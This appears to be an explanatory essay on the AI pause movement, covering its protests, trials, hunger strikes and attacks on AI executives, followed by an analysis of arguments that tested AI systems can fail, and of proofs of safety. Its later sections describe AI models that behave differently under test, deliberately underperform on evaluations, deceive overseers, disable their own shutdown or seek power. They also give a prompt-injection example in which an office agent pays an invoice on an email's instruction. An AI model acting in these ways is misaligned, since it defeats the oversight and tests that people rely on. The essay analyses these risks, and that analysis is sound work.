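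About three weeks later, Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's xAI. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* put the crowd at nearly 200. Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. The marchers included former technology workers, researchers and members of PauseAI. Stop AI also took part.

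In November the protests turned to *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, in a cycle that could leave people out. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, demonstrators at its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on "AI that itself develops AI", according to AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Coxon was there to support them. Placards read "RSI - Really stupid idea", according to Africanews' *US* (2026).

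The protests drew small crowds on a day when investors valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars. Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) reported about 30 people outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York and roughly three times as many in San Francisco. It also reported several arrests in New York, whereas IT之家's *要求遏制 AI 发展脚步* relayed a report of arrests in San Francisco. Neither account is first-hand, so it is unclear where the arrests took place.

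Two days later, PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* gives the turnout only as "hundreds".

PauseAI UK claims that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. A protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, the joint march eight months later, in February, drew about 300, and the November march drew hundreds. If the first protest drew 50 people, attendance doubled about every three months between the first two events, much faster than the group claims. But Pull the Plug brought perhaps half of the February crowd. If PauseAI brought the other 150, its attendance doubled about every five months.

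At the claimed rate, 300 people in February would become a little over 700 by November, and 150 would become about 360. "Hundreds" fits both figures, but it also fits no growth. Three data points, one of them a vague word, cannot establish exponential growth. Miller has said that nobody should take seven months seriously as a specific number. He also says that turnout depends on how much work organisers put in, and that a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he was busy. This conflicts with his statement to the press a year later that every protest the group holds is bigger than the last.

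In PauseAI UK's more ambitious scenario, a million people march in Westminster. If turnout started at 300 and doubled every seven months, it would take almost seven years to reach a million. Miller expects a serious but survivable AI disaster to draw such a crowd sooner. The jump in sign-ups after the Hugging Face attack gives this some support, though people who fill in a form may not come to a march.

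### The blockade and the trial

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police told them they were on private property and could continue on the public pavement a few feet away. Prosecutors say they refused to move. Officers cut the chain and took three protesters into custody, including Reichstadter.

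The case against one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher and trade unionist, became a platform for the group. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Kaufmyn cited a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". The argument is that chaining a door is a minor offence if the head of the company himself acknowledges such a danger. The defence also wanted Altman in court, and in November 2025 a member of its team walked on to a theatre stage in San Francisco and served Altman with a subpoena while he was speaking with the basketball coach Steve Kerr.

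The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for Kaufmyn as an expert witness, but the jury convicted her on all four counts. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) lists these as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with it, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety "as a means to an end". Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans".

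Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she would have to serve seven. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* adds that she could do 128 hours of community service instead of paying fines, and that the court ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer said that the judge had dismissed the business interference count on free-speech grounds and that she would contest the stay-away order. Kaufmyn was due to begin her jail term on 14 August.

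Kaufmyn appears to be the first person to serve a sentence for protesting AI. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) calls her the first to be jailed, but Reichstadter had already spent time in the county jail in December 2025, accused of breaking an order to keep away from OpenAI.

The trial brought the cause little publicity. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet at the group's press conference on the first morning, although Kaufmyn pointed out that the court had summoned her at a few days' notice. She and the other organisers have since turned to City Hall because they think legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies.

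### Hunger strikes

After dinner on 31 August 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. In a letter delivered on the first day, he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing advanced AI and do everything in his power to end the race to build it. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) describes how the protest spread to London, where Trazzi began fasting outside DeepMind and another activist, Denys Sheremet, joined him.

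Protesters in the two cities kept in touch. The San Francisco Standard (2025) describes a video call in which Reichstadter coached Sheremet on nutrition. Trazzi stopped after about six days. Amodei never replied, and Reichstadter continued for 30 days, until, he said, his body "was beginning to shut down".

Trazzi's demand was much easier to grant than Reichstadter's. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to give up its business whatever its competitors did. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to promise that DeepMind would stop if everyone else did too, and he hoped that enough such promises would add up to a coordinated pause. By the time of the February 2026 march, PauseAI could say that Hassabis supported a pause in principle, but this was weaker than the promise Trazzi had asked for.

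A new hunger strike began outside Anthropic in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes Elliot Callender, aged 22, who wanted the company to stop recursive self-improvement, spend its money lobbying for a treaty between two powers, and warn users about its product. A second protester had joined him. Callender said it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if he had to strike for more than 40 days, and he planned to move on to OpenAI afterwards. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reports that Callender had reached his tenth day by 2 December, and sees a gap between the movement's talk of apocalypse and its reluctance to take drastic measures.

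PauseAI believes that extinction is likely but expects a blockade to make a pause less likely. Its beliefs and tactics are therefore less contradictory than they look, though critics have long pointed to the gap between them.

### Threats and attacks

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to stay inside. People who called the police that day said Kirchner had threatened to go to the company's offices and "murder people". In a statement the same day, Stop AI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons, and that the group feared he would attack OpenAI's employees. Stop AI denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies.

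No attack followed. Kirchner disappeared, and nobody in Stop AI had seen him again by the time of the trial in 2026. Kaufmyn asked him on the group's livestream to get in touch. The accusations against Kirchner come from callers and his former colleagues, and no court has tested them.

PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI "since StopAI was founded", which does not rule out earlier cooperation. In February 2024 PauseAI held a joint demonstration at OpenAI under the banner "PauseAI / No AGI", the slogan from which Stop AI grew. Transformer reports that PauseAI also organised a protest that year with the man Stop AI had named.

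Five months later, prosecutors allege, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, setting fire to a gate. Within the hour he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026) reports that the district attorney charged him with attempting to kill both Altman and a security guard, and that federal prosecutors added charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm.

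Police found that the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's San Francisco home had a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction". The Justice Department said the document called for crimes against AI executives and investors, Henrys reports in *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home*. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported on a hearing where a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the man's mental health. The allegations were still unproven at that stage.

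He had been in contact with both groups. PauseAI said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after receiving "a firm 'yes'". Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, condemned violence and intimidation of any kind.

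Stop AI also said that it had removed both of its founders in 2025. But Gazetteer SF reported that one of the two, Reichstadter, was with Kaufmyn on the steps of City Hall on the morning of her trial, and described him as still affiliated with the group. Stop AI has five leaders and an open forum, so it may not have a clear boundary between members and friends.

Other attacks in 2026 had a wider range of targets. In April someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician in protest at plans for data centres. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and left graffiti about burning data centres. Mila's founder, Bengio, is one of the most prominent scientists to call for a pause. None of the groups in the table has been linked to either attack.

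Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that warnings of extinction drive people to violence. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but says that talk of imminent doom can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks it would be wrong to blame the violence on the existence of campaign groups. He sees a greater danger in ignoring the groups' concerns, as happened with the Luddites before they started breaking machines.

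The document in the Altman case uses the movement's vocabulary, which is evidence for Weiss-Blatt's view. But one man's case is weak evidence of a general effect, and he might have found another cause anyway. The groups have an obvious interest in Lubrano's answer. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, offered a version of it when she said that peaceful organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

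Campaigners have begun to police their language. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired a podcaster, John Sherman, to direct its public engagement. It parted with him soon afterwards, when it emerged that he had once called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risk.

### Do militants help or harm the moderates?

PauseAI forbids illegal action partly because of how it expects the public to react. Fournes calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" and predicts "an immune response" from society that would let the companies dismiss the whole movement as criminal. Pull the Plug, which drew some of its activists from the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, takes the opposite view. Sociologists have studied the same question in older movements, and call a militant wing's effect on support for the moderates the *radical flank effect*.

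Some findings support militant tactics. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines tracked the income of American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. Outside donations to moderate organisations rose as others in the movement became more radical, and he concluded that donors were funding the moderates as an alternative to the militants. Donation records alone cannot rule out other causes, such as the moderates' own victories.

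Experiments avoid that difficulty. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online, with 2,772 participants in total, for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, alongside a second group that the researchers varied. When the second group used radical tactics, people supported the moderate group more and saw it as less extreme, although its description had not changed. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

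A study of real protests had a similar result. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. The change is small, and the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't been exposed to the protests.

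Other studies suggest that extreme or violent protest can harm the cause itself. Across six experiments in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protesters used more extreme methods. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near non-violent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Wasow used rainfall to isolate the effect of violence in 1968, because rain keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. He estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent, possibly enough to decide that year's presidential election.

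These results are compatible because they measure different things. A blockade may make people like the blockaders less and a more moderate group slightly more, without changing the law. Violence does worse than disruption on most measures. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock's *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015) examined campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to topple a government or win independence. An armed group fighting alongside a peaceful campaign had no consistent direct effect on its success, but was associated with lower participation in it, which in turn lowered its chance of winning.

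Fournes's "immune response" is a prediction, not a measurement of opinion about AI. Testing it would require surveying the same people about a moderate group before and after a militant group's blockade, as researchers did with the M25 blockade. Stop AI's blockade would have been a poor test because so few people heard of the group.

There is also reason to doubt that this movement's moderates would gain what Friends of the Earth gained. The benefit in the experiments came from the contrast between groups, so the public must be able to tell them apart. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and their founders once belonged to the same organisation. After the attack on Altman's house, Elmore had to answer reporters' questions about a man she had never met.

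## Why might a system designed to be harmless fail without warning?

The pharmacy assistant that recommended an adult dose whenever a message mentioned a birthday was an invented case, and it could hurt only the people who asked it about medicines. Campaigners believe that far more capable systems could fail in much the same way. Their reasoning appears in pieces on the websites of PauseAI and ControlAI and in the writings of Yudkowsky and Soares. Put in order, it has six premises:

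1. Developers train behaviour into an AI system instead of writing it down, so their intentions do not settle how it behaves.
2. Tests cover few of the situations that the system will meet in use.
3. New abilities may appear that nobody forecast.
4. A capable system may act differently during a test.
5. Nobody could undo some failures of very capable systems.
6. The usual method of learning from failure is therefore unsafe for such systems.

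People draw two conclusions from this list. The modest one is that tests cannot rule out rare failures. The strong one is that catastrophe is likely if companies keep building more capable systems. Someone can accept the first and reject the second because they rest on different premises.

### Why good intentions are not enough

PauseAI's *AI models are unpredictable digital brains* describes modern models as "grown, not programmed". ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* also compares AI systems to organisms and adds that developers have no reliable way to set a system's goals precisely.

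Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that AI companies talk openly about how little they understand their models, but argue that nobody needs to understand a technology fully to tame or trust it. The history of aspirin partly supports this argument. Doctors recommended it for about seventy years before anyone explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They trusted it because millions of people had taken it and the results were known. A new AI model has no such record, and its maker may replace it within a year, so the companies' argument depends mostly on testing.

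One of PauseAI's examples is an experiment with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which a bug produced a system that did the opposite of what its makers wanted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bug was an ordinary programming mistake of the kind that also ruins hand-written software, and OpenAI itself reported it.

### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Suppose testers put 10,000 questions to the pharmacy assistant and it answers every one safely. Let *p* be the probability that any single use goes wrong. If the tests are independent of one another and resemble real use, the probability of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)^10,000. A large *p* would make such a clean result very unlikely. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which it would happen only one time in twenty:

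(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives 10,000 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The same steps lead to a general result called the *rule of three*, which is that after a large number *n* of tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence.

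If people use the assistant 100 million times a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000 failures a day. That is the upper limit based on the tests, not a forecast, and the true number could be zero. But a system that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and would then fail about 10,000 times a day. To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, the testers would need to run 300 million tests without a failure, which equals three days of public use.

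Testers deliberately look for failures instead of asking questions at random, so 10,000 of their tests should find more failures than 10,000 ordinary conversations would. But nobody can turn the results of such a search into a failure rate. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* compares the search to an Easter egg hunt in which no one knows how many eggs there are. Testers can count the failures they found, but they don't know how many are left for users to encounter.

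The limit of 3 in 10,000 also depends on both assumptions behind it. If the testers wrote 100 basic questions and reworded each a hundred times, they may have little more than 100 independent tests. The limit would then be about 3 in 100, or 3 million failures a day.

The other assumption, that the tests resemble real use, matters even more. Suppose that one real message in a hundred mentions a birthday, that none of the test questions does, and that the assistant always gets such messages wrong. Then:

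overall failure rate = 0.99 × (rate on other messages) + 0.01 × (rate on birthday messages)

The tests limit the failure rate to about 0.0003 only for messages that don't mention a birthday. The assistant fails on every message that does. About 1 in 100 real messages mention a birthday, so the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 100, and the assistant fails a million times a day, more than thirty times the supposed maximum. Testing another million questions without birthdays would not reveal the problem. Testing 10,000 randomly chosen real messages would have revealed it immediately, because about 100 of them would have mentioned a birthday, but the testers have no real messages to this assistant before its release.

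Yudkowsky uses a spacecraft failure to make the same point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay about building artificial superintelligence (ASI). NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can put a probe in a vacuum chamber on the ground, but they cannot reproduce eleven months of weightlessness there.

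Language models often cope surprisingly well with situations unlike those they trained on. This is a serious objection to premise 2, because a model that handles novelty well needs fewer tests. But *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025), a paper on keeping mobile networks running through unforeseen faults, notes that statistical theory cannot adequately explain how well they do. Without an explanation, nobody can predict where a model will stop coping. The paper concludes that handling the most extreme events probably requires something beyond current machine learning.

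A company can release a product to one user in a hundred and watch for failures. Because this tests the product in real use, the birthday problem would show up within hours. The method works when failures are frequent, visible and small. Some customers still get the wrong dose, so it depends on society being able to withstand the first few failures. Under premise 5, society can't do so with the most capable systems.

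### How safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Developers could also test every part of a system thoroughly and still miss a failure that arises from how the parts interact. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but valves that workers had left closed after maintenance blocked the water. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because it registered only the command to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted, although none of these faults would have caused a disaster on its own.

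Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. *Tight coupling* means one event follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have no time to step in. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, since each adds more interactions. A system with 20 parts has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and testers rarely try them all.

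An AI agent can fail even when each of its parts passes its own tests. An office assistant, for example, might combine a language model, a filter that checks what employees type, and a tool that pays invoices. The model reads "pay this account today" in a supplier's email and treats it as an order. The filter does not check emails from outside, and the tool makes any payment the model requests. Later changes to a model can cause trouble too. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* warns that further training may bring out dangerous abilities in a base model that evaluators had found safe.

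Berkeley researchers critical of Perrow studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have remarkably few accidents. They credited constant training, open reporting of mistakes and the freedom of junior staff to stop an operation. This is good evidence against the idea that accidents are inevitable on any timescale that matters. But those organisations became safe by learning from decades of crashes and near misses. Perrow accepted that most accidents have simpler causes, such as one broken part. His theory explains how harmless parts can produce a harmful system, but it doesn't predict how often this will happen.

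### Unexpected abilities and behaviour under test

To support the third premise, PauseAI notes that GPT-4's ability to hack websites without human help was not discovered until 18 months after the model finished training. The model had this ability, or nearly had it, while people were already using it.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a reason not to generalise from hacking to other abilities. Cyber operations take place entirely online, and training favours skills such as coding, where a computer can easily check the answer. CSIS expects most other abilities to emerge less dramatically and less evenly. If so, testers should usually get some warning of a dangerous ability, because weaker versions would appear first. For example, a model that can break into a bank should first be able to break into easier targets.

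Several companies' safety policies have relied on such early signs. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains how the signs could fail to appear. The early ability and the dangerous one might both emerge between two rounds of testing, or a single improvement might produce both at once. That improvement could come from better supporting software rather than a new model. When researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo such software, its success rate at exploiting one type of security flaw on the first attempt rose from 5 to 71 per cent. Barnett and Thiergart work at MIRI, which wants to halt this research, but their argument does not depend on that position. A successful test shows that a model can do at least that much, while a failed attempt may only show that the testers did not find the right method. CSIS may be right about most abilities,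 but the third premise holds if even one dangerous ability is an exception.

The fourth premise concerns whether tests show how the system really behaves. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* suggests that a system which knows people can switch it off might behave well until it is sure it can get rid of them. Barnett and Thiergart describe a less dramatic version, in which a model recognises a test of its hacking skills and deliberately does badly. In the birthday example, the untested messages would then be all those the system takes to be real, and the formula above would put no limit on how often it fails with them.

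Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, has argued that systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers several chances to catch and correct them. This seems likely for the first attempts, since even a clever system needs information about how its testers work. But developers who train away every deception they notice cannot be sure whether they have removed the tendency to deceive or only the deceptions that were easy to spot. They face a similar problem when they set traps by giving a model a chance to misbehave when it seems that no one is watching. If the model misbehaves, they know it is untrustworthy, but if it does not, it may be trustworthy or may have recognised the trap. Researchers have tested existing models for this behaviour, and their results matter more here than further reasoning.

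### Failures that nobody could undo

PauseAI's page on extinction addresses how bad a failure would be, which the first four premises leave open. PauseAI warns that even if almost every model behaves well, "a single rogue AI is all it takes". ControlAI concedes that today's systems are not powerful or autonomous enough to cause a catastrophe, but it expects the danger to grow as they become more capable.

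Yudkowsky uses the loss of NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander to illustrate the limits of building AI systems that people can correct after release. The lander was designed to accept software updates by radio, and in November 1982 engineers sent one to look after its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive updates to fix the error, and NASA never regained contact. An AI system would similarly prevent its own correction if it disabled its off switch or persuaded its operators not to use it.

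NASA lost one lander, though, and went on to build others. The comparison shows how a failure can become irreversible for a project, but not that an AI failure would be irreversible for humanity. As a reader commented under Yudkowsky's essay, that depends on the kind of failure. If a badly aligned system secretly seeks power, people might not get another chance after one failure. If it only cheats to earn its reward or behaves erratically in new situations, people would probably survive and could try again. Supporting the fifth premise therefore requires explaining why a failure would involve power-seeking, not only why failures happen.

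*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts that recovery from some incidents would be impossible, but proposes making them rarer by strengthening society's defences. Its measures would preserve the physical and institutional conditions for containing an AI system, however capable it becomes, and prepare essential services to survive containment, since stopping a system might mean shutting down infrastructure people depend on. The paper considers this more feasible than slowing AI development or solving alignment. Campaigners can reply that these defences are untested against a superintelligence. A power grid that can run without the internet would still be worth having.

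The sixth premise is that if some failures are irreversible, the method that made aircraft carriers safe can't be used for them. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that failing on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes a time when people can observe failures and learn from them from a later time when "failure kills the observer". People must therefore learn to control dangerous systems only from experiments on systems too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether he can be trusted with a billion, a test that a thief would pass by returning the ten dollars.

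One commenter on the essay points out that his opponents disagree with him about how much developers can learn before the first dangerous attempt, not about whether there will be one. If a type of bad behaviour appears early, researchers can study it in weaker models. If it appears late, they can use the weaker models to help with safety work. How well such lessons carry over to stronger systems is a question of degree, which can't be settled by the examples of the spacecraft and the ten dollars.

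Another reader noted that surviving the first dangerous model would not be enough either. Suppose that this model carries a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe, and that the risk of each later model is independent. If the risks fall slowly, to 1 in 101, 1 in 102 and so on, the chance of surviving every model up to the one with a risk of 1 in *N* is 99/*N*. This chance is one half after 99 models and approaches zero as more are built. If the risks instead fall as the squares, from 1 in 10² to 1 in 11², 1 in 12² and so on, the chance of surviving any number of models stays above 90 per cent. Both sequences start with the same risk, so the difference in long-run survival depends on how much safer developers make each model than the one before.

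### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such a dangerous first attempt will happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Inventing a method is quick, but hospitals, banks and armies take much longer to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators, and they move slowest where mistakes would do the most harm.

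This bears on premises 5 and 6. A system can do great damage only if it has power as well as intelligence, and people decide how much power to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would put a system in charge of something important before it had performed reliably in less important work. A machine that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail there first, where it would do little damage. They add that companies can supplement alignment by restricting what a system may access, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous equipment. In Perrow's terms, these measures loosen the coupling. People could then learn from failures in AI as they did in aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than restrict who may develop the technology.

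Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits many ordinary products well but is weaker in two places. First, a record of good behaviour in unimportant work does not protect against a system that behaves well because the work is unimportant, so the reply to premises 5 and 6 depends on premise 4 being false or at least manageable. Second, the slow institutions they describe govern how customers adopt AI, not what happens inside the company that builds it. PauseAI's *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* warns that a model might copy or improve itself in the laboratory before anyone has decided to release it. CSIS treats July's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an early example of strong abilities combined with loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the world survived the break-in and can learn from it.

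A dispute over the speed of change may be easier to settle. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper about AI agents, agrees that institutions hold back adoption, but predicts that agents will improve abruptly once software can check their work reliably enough. It commits to retracting that prediction if the improvement is smooth, which would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

### What each conclusion needs

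A system designed to be harmless can still fail without warning because developers have to judge it by its tests, and no practical number of tests can rule out a rare failure or one in a situation the testers left out. Unforeseen abilities and altered behaviour under test would make this problem worse, but it would exist without them. This conclusion is hard to dispute. However, medicines and aeroplanes can also fail in ways that tests missed, and people use them anyway, so the possibility of such failures cannot by itself justify a ban.

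Premises 5 and 6 matter only for the strong conclusion, and they are not sufficient for it, because "some failures could not be undone" does not mean that such a failure is likely. Campaigners therefore add the claim that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources, avoid being switched off and keep its goal unchanged. PauseAI uses this to argue that most goals would be bad for people, even if nobody gave the system a hostile one. MIRI states the strong conclusion without hedging. Its research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developing such AI would end life on Earth. The middle of their book tells a story of how this might happen, but they offer it only as an example, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book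 Review* notes.

A reviewer in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, considers the thesis unproven. It depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines the last question for scenarios in which people lose control gradually. He objects that these scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and change course. Protest groups such as PauseAI are one example of such opposition. His criticism applies less to a sudden takeover, which would leave little time to organise.

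However, someone could support a pause without accepting the strong conclusion. They might think catastrophe is unlikely and still back PauseAI's demand, which Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes restate in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, just as a passenger might refuse to board an aeroplane with a 2 per cent chance of crashing. PauseAI makes the same comparison with a figure of 14 per cent, which it gives as AI researchers' average estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome from superintelligence. This precautionary argument still needs premise 5, but only as a real possibility. Anyone making it also has to weigh the risk against what people would lose by waiting.

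PauseAI's choice of trigger is less consistent with its own premises. It wants governments to press the "Pause Button" when evaluations show that AI is entering the danger zone. But if tests miss abilities and capable systems can hide them, evaluations may not reveal the danger until after AI has entered that zone. Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat a worrying test result as the latest point at which to act. On that view, a clean result is a poor reason to continue, and although a bad result is a good reason to stop, a pause that waits for one may begin too late.

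## Can advanced AI be proved safe, or proved impossible to make safe?

If tests cannot rule out a rare failure, a developer might look for a mathematical proof of safety instead. Engineers already have such proofs for some software, and several prominent AI researchers want them for advanced AI. Stop AI believes nobody will ever prove a superintelligence safe, and concludes that governments should ban it permanently.

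### What Stop AI claims about proof

In an August 2024 proposal to governments, revised in February 2025, Stop AI argues that nobody should build AGI because nobody can have experimental evidence that it will "stay safe forever". In a press release, Stop AI (2025) puts the burden of proving "absolute safety" on the developers. The 2024 proposal also calls for a federal agency whose members "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve", which would leave the agency badly placed to notice if somebody solved it.

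In October 2024 the group went further and put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99 per cent, because nobody can prove its safety "experimentally or mathematically". Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, conceded in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that this was "a reasoning leap" and tried to fill in the missing steps. He argued that AGI's safety cannot be tested in advance because AGI does not exist yet, and cannot be proved mathematically because nobody can accurately model how a machine that modifies itself will affect the world. He also argued that failures would then build up over time until they became lethal.

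Ellen relied on other people's work for the claim that no control system could catch enough of these failures. He cited Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who compiled a list of limits to control. He also drew on Forrest Landry, a philosopher who argues that machines need conditions, such as extreme temperatures, that would kill people.

The lack of a proof of safety does not make extinction 99 per cent likely. Ellen reaches that figure by letting the risk accumulate over time. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to 99 per cent only after about 46,000 years, and if the annual risk falls fast enough, the total never reaches 99 per cent. One commenter called the core arguments "crankery" and asked why failures should build up at all, since people who run semiconductor factories notice errors and correct them. Ellen replied that he had never claimed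 to have a mathematical proof, and that Landry was working with another researcher on a formal model.

### Turing's proof and the problem of harm

Mathematicians have proved some limits on what computers can do. Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero finishes, while one that counts up from ten until it reaches nine never does. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish.

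Suppose someone has written such a checker, *H*, which always determines correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. She could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs *H* to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. Contrary loops for ever if *H* returns "halts", and stops if *H* returns "runs for ever". If she gives Contrary its own text, it does the opposite of whatever *H* returns, so *H* is wrong either way and no such checker can exist. Mathematicians call a problem *undecidable* if no program can answer every instance of it correctly.

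In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this result to harm. They imagine a checker that takes any program and its data and determines whether running it will harm people. They then describe a program that first runs an arbitrary program *T* in isolation, where *T* can't hurt anyone, and, if *T* halts, runs a procedure that does harm people. The combined program is harmful exactly when *T* halts, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

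Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the point to other properties of what programs compute. For example, no checker can determine for every program whether it ever outputs a particular word. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, as covering any property that some programs have and others lack. Being shorter than 100 lines is such a property, and anyone can check it.

These theorems rule out a single method that judges every possible program correctly, but they do not rule out proofs about particular programs. *The verification gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, overlooks this distinction when it cites Rice's theorem to show that "absolute control" of general-purpose AI is impossible. A developer can use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" and refuse to run any program it has not cleared. She will reject some safe programs, but Turing's proof does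 not rule out such a checker.

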